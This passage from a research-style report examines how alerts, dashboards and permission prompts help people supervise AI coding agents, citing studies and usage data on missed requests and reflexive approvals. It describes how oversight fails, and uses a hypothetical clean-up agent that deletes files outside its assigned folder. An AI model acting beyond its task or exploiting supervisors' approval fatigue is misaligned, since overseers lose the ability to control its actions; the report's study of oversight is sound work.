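- It also recommends holding back an alert when the distraction could itself cause a hazard. A routine request could wait while the programmer is approving something irreversible.

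The FAA recommends that manufacturers who add a separate tactile system to an existing aircraft rank its alerts against any tactile alerts already on board and make sure pilots can understand each one. The alerts on a watch that buzzes for messages, meetings and deleted files would need to be ranked and checked in the same way, but the wearer usually installs the apps one at a time, without anyone ranking their alerts.

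### Automated cars and the EU AI Act

A supervisor may fail to respond even to an alert that reaches two senses. *UN Regulation No. 157* covers this case for cars with automated lane keeping, which can drive themselves within a lane under certain conditions. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", and the car suspends any other activities it has been showing on its own displays. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car stops itself.

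The regulation has been in force since January 22, 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

Both measures would be useful for AI agents, whatever sense the alert uses. Suspending the display gives the driver less to look at, which makes a visual message more likely to be noticed. Software could do the same by covering the programmer's other windows, though she would tolerate that only in a real emergency. Stopping the car limits the damage if the driver misses the alert. Similarly, if an agent paused before a flagged deletion, missing the alert would only delay the work.

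Pausing also causes problems when most alerts are false. In the example, the agents would stop about 200 times for harmless actions and wait each time for the programmer to answer. She might start approving actions without looking, to keep the work moving. A designer would therefore do better to have the agents pause only before actions that can't be undone. The designer also can't rely on requirements written for a car to decide how the alert should reach her, because she may not be wearing her watch.

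Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals more directly with human oversight of AI, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An ordinary coding agent may well fall outside that class. The Act takes effect in stages. Once Article 14 applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. They will also have to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

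The article doesn't specify a modality, so a provider could comply with or without haptic alerts. It also doesn't limit the number of alerts or the share that may be false, though these will probably affect oversight more than the choice of modality. To show that its overseers don't rely too much on alerts, a provider could plant some harmful actions that trigger no alert and count how many of them the overseers find.

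## Experiments with dashboards for supervising AI agents

Developers who run several coding agents at once seem to get more done with an oversight dashboard, a screen that summarises what the agents are doing and shows which ones need a human. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested one at Microsoft Research. With the dashboard, 16 developers completed 63% more tickets (small, defined coding jobs) per minute and spent less effort tracking their agents. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The dashboard's alerts were all visual, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether sound or vibration would help people supervise software agents.

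### What a dashboard shows and which agent comes first

A typical dashboard shows each agent's state, unanswered requests, a log of recent actions and a short summary of the work so far. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their state, includes a sample dashboard for one person overseeing twelve agents. A strip along the top has a coloured segment for each agent. A table shows each agent's health, current task and time since its last "heartbeat", a regular signal that its software is still running.

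The table puts the agents that most need attention at the top. In the sample, an agent that the system can no longer reach comes first, followed by one it has quarantined. This order makes sense for technical failures, but the programmer's clean-up agent from section one would probably be near the bottom, because an agent can be reachable, healthy and busy while it deletes the wrong files.

*Calm Agent* (2026), a design for monitoring background agents during other work, draws on a model that explains where people look by four factors: how prominent the information is, how much effort looking takes, how often they expect something new, and how much the information matters to their task. Four separate logs do badly on the first two, because the line about the deletions looks like every other line and the programmer has to switch windows to see it. A dashboard can fix both problems, but if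 its cards rarely show anything that needs her attention, she will still look at them less and less.

*The Signal Rail* (2026) points out that many command-line tools show an agent's state in words such as "working" or "waiting", so from across the room a thinking agent looks the same as one with a stalled connection. The paper proposes a row of moving symbols with a different pattern for each state. It also notes that people in earlier tests could not read unlabelled codes of colour and motion. Giving each agent its own vibration may cause the same problem.

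Other designs help the supervisor catch up on what an agent has done when she checks the dashboard. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents an interactive diagram of a coding agent's actions that lets the user intervene. *Sidekick* (2026) presents a display of each agent's state with a structured history and video replay. It is designed for agents that operate a computer through its windows and buttons.

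### How developers keep track of several agents

Before building their dashboard, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at their research organisation who regularly ran agents in parallel. Half were PhD interns, and the others were software engineers, senior researchers and engineering managers. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agents running, 49% with one agent and 6% without AI. Running three agents at a time was most common, although one person sometimes gave small jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

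Ten of the 14 people arranged their windows to see every agent at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Some watched for a spinner or a blinking dot to stop. Neither arrangement was reliable, because people often missed an update when they turned away from the agents, even briefly.

These developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error, or took much longer than expected. They most often missed the questions and errors, which needed the quickest response. Some returned to a session and found that the agent had been waiting for an answer. One developer occasionally missed alerts while absorbed in another agent's work.

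A stalled agent wastes time but usually does no damage, so these misses probably had minor consequences. The interviews are less informative about serious misses, because developers could describe only the ones they later discovered. A stalled agent is much easier to notice than one that has quietly finished the wrong work, because the stalled agent's work isn't done.

### How ParallelPilot signals that an agent needs attention

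ParallelPilot runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools. Its planning page works out which tickets depend on each other or change the same file, then divides them among the agents. A logger records what each agent does and writes summaries at different lengths. The dashboard shows a card for each ticket, in columns for finished, current and upcoming work. While an agent is working on a ticket, the card is blue and shows the files the agent has touched and one line about what it is doing.

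An AI model checks the logs for long inactivity, errors, requests for input and messages that the work is complete. If it finds one of the first three, the card turns yellow, glows and blinks, and shows a one-line explanation. A completion message turns the card green and prompts the developer to check the result before moving the card to the finished column. The dashboard refreshes about every two and a half seconds.

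These signals attract attention and give a brief description, but they don't rank the agents. If three cards blink at once, the developer has to choose where to start. The planning page helps somewhat by starring a ticket whose completion would free an agent for another job.

In the example from section one, the request to install a library would make one agent's card blink yellow. The card of the agent deleting files would stay blue, because that agent is active, has hit no error and has made no request. The wrong folder might appear in the list of files, but nothing would draw the programmer's attention to it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their four cues may not cover everything that needs a person's attention. A watch that vibrated whenever a card turned yellow would not alert the programmer to the deletions either.

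A watch could also alert supervisors who are away from their screens. In the researchers' example, a fictional developer is getting up for a break when a card starts blinking, and she answers the agent before she leaves. If the agent had asked a minute later, it would have waited until she came back and looked at the screen.

### Faster work without more control

In the experiment, 16 of the company's research and engineering staff worked for 20 minutes with the ParallelPilot dashboard and 20 minutes without it. In each session, they used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and had six tickets for a different small app. One app was for dating and the other for social shopping, and the researchers balanced which app came first and which was used with the dashboard. Fifteen participants described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

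| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 | Yes |
| Noticing when an agent finished, stalled or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
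| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

The 63% rise in tickets per minute reflects both 36% more tickets and less time spent on them. It may understate the benefit, because 14 people finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot and had nothing left to do, compared with eight people without it. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first also said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, which would narrow the measured difference.

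We can't tell how much of the gain came from the blinking cards, because the tool also planned the work, kept agents out of each other's files and wrote the summaries. People whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most tended to gain most in tickets per minute (a correlation of 0.62), whereas improvements in monitoring had no significant link with output. This suggests that much of the extra speed came from better planning, but the evidence is weak because the study had only 16 people. The use of an extra agent may also be partly due to the software, since its default plan uses three.

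The improvement in noticing is more relevant to alerts. Self-ratings of awareness are usually suspect, but this one is probably informative because developers tend to find out when an agent has been waiting. A stronger test would count unanswered requests and measure how long the others waited, but Long and colleagues don't report either figure.

Participants gave two kinds of reasons for not feeling more in control. A yellow card showed them which agent to look at, but they had to read a busy agent's code to judge whether it had chosen the right approach. Some also felt they knew the code less well. They checked on the agents less often with the dashboard, whereas clicking between sessions without it had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. One described this as "giving up my internal representation." Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions once the plan showed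 the next step.

This is a mild form of the out-of-the-loop problem, and it appeared after only 20 minutes. The experiment can't show whether it also lowered the quality of the work, because participants didn't have to review or merge any code and the researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a real change. When asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

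Even a warning about the code itself may not make people check it carefully. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which many developers accepted harmful code even though a monitor had warned them about it. A vibration could help those who overlooked such a warning, but it would do little for those who saw it and accepted the code anyway.

### Where checking breaks down

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, described in section one, shows that a supervisor can turn to the right agent and still fail to fix its mistakes. Participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects, and the rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. It was 17% for the six beginners in Python, 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones. Participants who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did, so practice with agents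 doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the work.

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had fared, then did three more. They fixed nearly twice as many silent defects in the second round:

| Stage reached | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
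| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

The last row includes two defects that people fixed without a targeted test. In both rounds, the largest drop was between the first two stages, where people did some extra checking but never examined what was likely to be wrong. They checked no more often in the second round but interpreted the evidence better. Of those who had evidence of the defect in front of them, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

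Every participant received feedback on the first three solutions, so this improvement may have come from the feedback, from practice, or from both. If feedback was the cause, a dashboard could help by showing supervisors which problems they missed the previous week. Participants' confidence barely changed between rounds, falling from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

An alert about one fault did little to help participants notice the next one. They caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The higher rate immediately after a failure, described in section one, seems to have worn off quickly.

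The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heart and breathing measures with a watch. The results give little support to the idea that such signals can show when a supervisor has stopped evaluating an agent's work. If they could, the watch could buzz at that moment, even when the agent's software had detected nothing. The measures from the watch did not reliably differ between fixed and missed defects, or between the three kinds of task. Signs of arousal declined over the session as people settled in.

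Eye movements differed between tasks where people fixed the defect and tasks where they missed it, but the differences seem to reflect variation between people more than lapses in any one person's attention. Across all participants, people's eyes made 169 jumps a minute when they fixed the defect and 197 when they missed it. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, this difference was no longer significant. The rate at which people's eyes came to rest on something was lower on fixed tasks across all participants, but higher on fixed tasks among these 16.

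Typing was a better clue to whether people fixed the defect. They spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed it, presumably because they stopped to read and think, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. This measure would be hard to use outside a laboratory because a supervisor who stops typing could also be on the phone.

### Showing which part of a project has changed

People who know that something needs checking still have to work out what an agent's change affects. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to show this. The display presents a software project as a diagram of up to eight modules, each with a particular function, joined by arrows labelled with verbs such as "feeds into". A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files, and any module the agent changes stays highlighted until the developer's next request. A list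 records everything the agent has added, altered or removed.

Sixteen people with experience of coding agents took part. Half had the diagram beside the usual chat window, and half had only the chat. Each person had three tasks of up to 15 minutes on a text-formatting library, each building on the last. Afterwards they answered questions about how the code worked.

The two groups understood the features they had built about equally well, with median scores out of 16 of 6.0 with the diagram and 5.5 without it. Each group earned 44 points in total on this part, but the group with the diagram earned more of them for explaining how parts of the project worked together (37, compared with 27) and fewer for locating code (7, compared with 17). Knowing how the parts work together is probably more useful to a supervisor. If an agent deletes a file, she can search for where it was, but she needs to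 know what depended on it.

People with the diagram took about as long on the later tasks as on the first, while those with only the chat slowed by a median of 4.5 minutes. This was the only comparison of understanding or speed whose 95% interval excluded zero. Chou and colleagues had not planned it and treat it as the best candidate for replication.

Workload ratings were mixed on a version of the NASA-TLX that ran from 0 to 6. The diagram group reported slightmore mental demand (a median of 2.0, compared with 1.5) but less effort (1.0, compared with 1.5), and the groups reported equal frustration. The diagram group also rated their own performance much worse (3.5, compared with 1.0, where 0 means perfect), although everyone in both groups passed every test. Some people may have read the performance scale the wrong way round, a problem that NASA's manual mentions, or they may have realised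 how much they didn't understand. With eight people in each group, the difference in performance ratings could also be due to chance.

Participants who had the diagram still didn't check everything. The agent's work led to 19 updates that named the affected modules, but they followed up on an affected part after only nine. All eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. They still used the code and tests to verify changes, and they gave 43 of their 47 instructions through the chat. On average they trusted the agent slightly less than the other group, which may be good in a supervisor.

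The experiment included no planted defects, so it can't show whether the diagram reduces errors. It also involved only one agent at a time. But a display like this could help with the deletions described in section one, because it might highlight a module that the programmer had never asked the clean-up agent to touch. She would still have to be looking at the display to notice, so it would pair well with an alert that reaches her when she is looking elsewhere, provided that the software can tell which changes fall outside the agent's task.

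### Alerts by sound and touch

None of these experiments compared alerts to different senses. *Sidekick* comes closest. It compares its own display of agents' states with text in the chat window or at the edge of the user's attention, but this mainly tests how and where to present a message. Developers have written plug-ins that turn a coding agent's notifications into vibrations, and researchers have built wearable devices for giving tasks to agents, but neither is evidence that vibration helps supervisors miss less.

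Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied how much an AI assistant in a car should report to the driver while it carries out a task in several steps. They recommend that the assistant report openly at first, to establish trust, and more briefly as it proves reliable, with adjustments for the stakes and the situation. A designer could apply this to haptic alerts by having a watch buzz after each step in the first week and later only before an irreversible action. The risk is that the supervisor would get fewer alerts just as she stopped checking for herself.

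For now, predictions about touch have to rely on experiments with cockpits, drones and cars, where a second modality reduced misses mainly when people were overlooking the first alert. A vibration would therefore probably have added little to the ParallelPilot experiment, in which participants sat in front of three screens for 20 minutes and already rated their noticing at 6.19 out of 7. In an ordinary working day, however, developers leave their screens to go to meetings, read on paper and make coffee, and they can't see a blinking card while they are away.

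### What a fair test would compare

ParallelPilot would be a good starting point for such a test because its software already decides when an agent needs attention. Researchers could leave that decision alone and change only the signal:

| Signal | Compare it with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking card and a banner over the current window | Blinking card alone | The benefit of a more conspicuous visual alert |
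| Blinking card and chime | Card and banner | The benefit of an alert that doesn't depend on looking at the screen |
| Blinking card and vibration | Card and chime | Any advantage of touch over sound |
| Vibration alone | Card and vibration | What the card adds, and how often one lapse defeats both signals |

Researchers should first adjust the banner, the chime and the vibration until people at a quiet desk notice them about equally well. Each signal should then come at the same moment and lead to the same message on the screen.

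The test should also vary what the message contains. Half of the alerts could name only the agent, and the other half could also describe the problem, such as "deleting files outside its folder". Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that a better description may prevent more errors than a better signal. Testing both in the same experiment would show which deserves more of a designer's effort.

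Participants would need real work of their own, such as reviewing code with known bugs, so that researchers could measure how much an alert disrupted their work by counting the bugs they missed just after it. The agents could replay recorded runs so that everyone faced the same events, and each run would end if the participant stopped the agent. Participants should spend part of the session working away from the desk, where sound and touch ought to have the largest advantage over the card.

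A half-day session might contain 8 harmful actions that trigger an alert, 4 that don't, and 24 false alerts. A quarter of the alerts would be correct, which is probably a larger share than in ordinary work. The 4 harmful actions without alerts are needed to test whether people with a wristband stop reading the logs.

By the estimate in section seven, researchers would need about 290 detected harmful actions for each signal to tell a miss rate of 30% from one of 20%. If each session included eight such actions, the study would need about 37 people, each completing one session with every signal. Testing five signals, including the card alone, would take 185 half-day sessions. A first study could test only the card alone, the card with a chime and the card with a vibration, which would take 111 sessions.

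That would still be a weak test for the undetected actions. With 148 of them for each signal, researchers could reliably detect a rise in misses from 50% to about 66%, but could easily overlook a smaller one. Comparisons between places, or between short and full descriptions, would be less precise because they would use only part of the data.

The main result should be a count of misses and wrong responses. Someone who doesn't know which signal a participant received should judge whether each response was right. Researchers should also measure workload and how long people kept the wristband on.

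If the chime and the vibration prevented the same number of misses, developers could choose whichever suited their office. If people who got the vibration answered more alerts but also missed more of the harmful actions that the software didn't detect, the choice would depend on how many such actions there are.

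## How people supervise AI agents at work

A supervisor may miss an agent's request, or may approve it without judging whether the action is safe. A vibration can help only with the first problem. Interviews and usage data from 2025 and 2026 provide much more evidence of the second, although this may be because the published data include approvals but not how long requests went unanswered.

### Oversight before, during and after a run

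*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality. The researchers chose heavy users because they expected less experienced people to have more trouble with the same things.

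The developers did much of their oversight before an agent started work, by writing standing instructions about the project and limiting what the agent could do. One kept a list of things that the agent must never delete, which could have protected the files described in section one without any alert. Others kept the default settings, and several felt that they had little control over how an agent worked.

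Developers also planned the work with the agent. They questioned its plan, broke large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much to explain, because an agent may overlook a requirement that seems too obvious to mention, but at some point explaining takes more effort than the agent saves.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its account of its reasoning. The researchers think this is because small tasks finish quickly. Developers who spotted a problem during a run relied on indirect clues, such as the run taking too long. Software can detect a long run with a timer, so it could alert the developer with a vibration even if it can't judge the agent's work. An early alert could also reduce wasted effort, because developers found that correcting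 an agent in the middle of a run was unreliable. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

The interviews dealt most with reviewing finished work. Agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it harder to follow than code they had written themselves. When they asked an agent to fix one thing, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. If the programmer's watch buzzed after every run, each correction would bring her back for another full review.

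How much the developers checked depended on the project. One said of work on a larger system, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. A single alert setting would probably not suit both kinds of work.

### Shortcuts in reviewing

Developers often treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results take much less time to read than code, and one developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee the tests. But tests are hard to guarantee. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the silent defects passed every check that participants had received.

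Some developers also reviewed the agent's plan instead of its work, assuming the agent had followed the plan. The plan for the programmer's clean-up agent might have looked fine, because it would have mentioned only one folder. Other developers skimmed the agent's summary, output or function names for anything odd. Skimming could reveal a file from the wrong folder but is less likely to reveal a subtle error inside a file.

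When developers didn't know a programming language or library well, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." But someone so new to Go was in a poor position to judge the code. Another developer gave the same job to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though agreement is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

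The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything agents do. The interviews can't measure how often a shortcut let an error through.

### When developers want an agent to check in

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents about how much they wanted to be involved. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper doesn't give the preferences of the other eight. The most common worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13 people) and losing their understanding of the code (12).

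These answers support fewer and better-chosen interruptions, but a check-in at the next milestone could have come too late to save the programmer's files. Many people who chose milestones may also want to know about risky actions immediately. A developer who expects a milestone will probably look at the screen around that time anyway, so a vibration seems more useful for unexpected events.

The survey led to Hedwig, an experimental coding agent that learns when to ask for approval. The developer can set fixed rules, such as a ban on changing files in a certain folder. For other actions, a statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In a demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently with actions that scored above 0.90, went ahead with those between 0.20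 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and asked first about anything lower.

Learning from approvals is risky because if a programmer approves five requests without reading them, Hedwig may learn not to ask about the sixth. Hedwig also records how carefully people review changes, which might reduce this problem, but Shukla and colleagues tested it only on invented histories.

Hedwig received the history of an imaginary cautious developer, then carried out two small tasks involving 11 changes. Another AI model judged that this developer would want to approve four of the changes in advance. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked about only two of the four, even though its written instructions covered them all. For an imaginary permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude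 Code never asked.

Each result comes from a single run, and Hedwig had learned from 60 decisions beforehand, so the results are weak evidence that it chooses better moments to ask. They also can't show whether people would answer well. Shukla and colleagues estimate that an unnecessary check-in takes about two seconds of a developer's time, but someone who answers a question about unfamiliar code that quickly probably hasn't judged the code.

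### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve them by reflex. Anthropic has an interest in that interpretation, because it published the figure to explain why an automated check would replace most of these requests.

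The approval rate can't show this by itself. Suppose two supervisors each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 should be rejected. One judges every request correctly, and the other rejects 30 at random without reading any:

| Supervisor | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| Rejects 30 at random | About 29 | About 29 | 97% |

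We can't tell whether a 97% approval rate is too high without knowing how many requests people should have rejected. If only one request in 1,000 deserved rejection, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who approved 97% would reject at least 29 harmless requests in every 1,000.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, a much higher share than for permission requests. This fits the interviews, in which developers described putting a lot of effort into planning. But people may reject a safe plan because they want a different approach, so the gap doesn't prove that they read permission requests less carefully.

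The 97% approval rate also leaves out requests that people have told the agent not to make. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with requests bypassed. If people mainly exempt routine commands, the remaining requests should deserve more scrutiny, which would make the high approval rate more worrying. But the least careful people may no longer receive requests, so those who still do may be more careful than average. Bypassing requests isn't always careless, since an agent working on a disposable prototype may have little to damage.

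### A dangerous request among routine ones

Researchers can learn more by planting a request that people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in which one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The proportion who stopped it was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

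A vibration alert would not have helped the testers who approved the command, because they had already noticed the request. The result is much better evidence of poor judgement than the 97% approval rate, but it may exaggerate the problem in ordinary work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some may have read the command without recognising the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

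The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue. However, people who approve requests without reading them may also answer more requests, so careless testers would be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50. Choosing at random when the dangerous command appeared would help to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers did this.

### How oversight changes with experience

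As people gain experience, they give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

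Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections, because a person who has turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks. In addition, people who found the agent unhelpful may have quit long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users may never have been typical beginners.

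An AI model classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, people wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which suggests that they were following its work to some extent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, much like the long runs that alerted developers in the interviews. Nobody counted the turns that people should have interrupted but didn't, so it is unclear from the 9% interruption rate whether experienced users supervise well.

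Once people turn approvals off, a watch has no permission requests to signal, but it could still signal questions. Claude Code asks more than twice as many questions on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When it stops on its own, the most common reason (35%) is to offer a choice between approaches, so a buzz would often mean that the supervisor has a design decision to make. Only 11% of these stops are for approval or confirmation.

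Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several plans would use an automated check by default from August 14, 2026. The check blocks actions that seem risky, and Claude Code then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the check works well, people should receive fewer requests, and a larger share of them should deserve attention. This would strengthen the case for using a vibration to signal requests, but Anthropic gives no figures for how carefully people answer the remaining ones.

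### Alerts in current products

Agent products already offer several kinds of alert. Anthropic describes Claude Code's "agent view" as a single screen that shows what every session is doing and which ones need input. Users can also set up a desktop notification for when the agent is waiting for input or permission, according to Anthropic's customisation guide. According to Vibe Island's *Claude Code notifications on Mac*, a guide from the maker of another alert tool, desktop notifications appear automatically in only three terminal programs. In others, users can turn on the terminal's bell.

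For people away from their desks, Anthropic offers phone notifications when a long task finishes or the agent needs a decision. These depend on Remote Control, a feature for continuing a session on another device. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* describes the feature as a research preview that is off by default on Team and Enterprise plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also produce desktop notifications when it finishes a turn or needs approval (Alford, 2026, *My setup for Claude Code + Codex Notifications*).

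Depending on the owner's settings, phones can vibrate for notifications and often forward them to a paired watch. Some supervisors therefore probably already receive haptic alerts from their agents, but this doesn't necessarily mean they miss fewer of the agents' requests.

An older version of Anthropic's documentation describes a notification that came after Claude Code had waited 60 seconds for input. The notification resembles the delayed backup signal suggested in section two, but came only if the agent had stopped.

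### Telling unnoticed requests from unexamined ones

Interviews show that both problems occur. Some of the developers interviewed for ParallelPilot returned to find an agent waiting for an answer, and those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described skimming finished work. The interviews can't show how common either problem is, and neither can the Hedwig survey, because it covered preferences and worries.

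Product logs could provide better evidence if they recorded when a request appeared, when the user opened it and when she answered. If she opened a request 40 minutes after it appeared, she may have overlooked it, or seen a notification and decided to finish something else first. If she approved it half a second after opening it, she can't have examined it closely, though a glance may be enough for a familiar command. Anthropic's published figures don't include these times, so they can't be used to estimate how many requests people overlook.

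The two failures also have different consequences. When an agent waits for permission, an unnoticed request delays the work, whereas an unexamined approval lets the action go ahead. Suppose agents make 100 dangerous requests and abandon any that nobody answers within an hour. As in section seven, the programmer notices 70% of silent badges and 95% of badges that come with a buzz. If she rejects 13.6% of the dangerous requests she notices, like Anthropic's testers, the results are roughly:

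| Outcome | Badge alone | Badge and buzz |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 10 | 13 |
| Approved | 60 | 82 |
| Abandoned without an answer | 30 | 5 |

The buzz would lead to about 22 more dangerous actions going ahead. Her judgement may be much better on her own projects, but the buzz would still lead to more dangerous approvals unless she rejected every dangerous request she noticed. The benefit is that harmless work would wait less time for her.

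By contrast, if a supervisor misses a warning about an action already in progress, such as a series of deletions, the damage continues until someone stops it. A buzz gives her a chance to prevent some of that damage.
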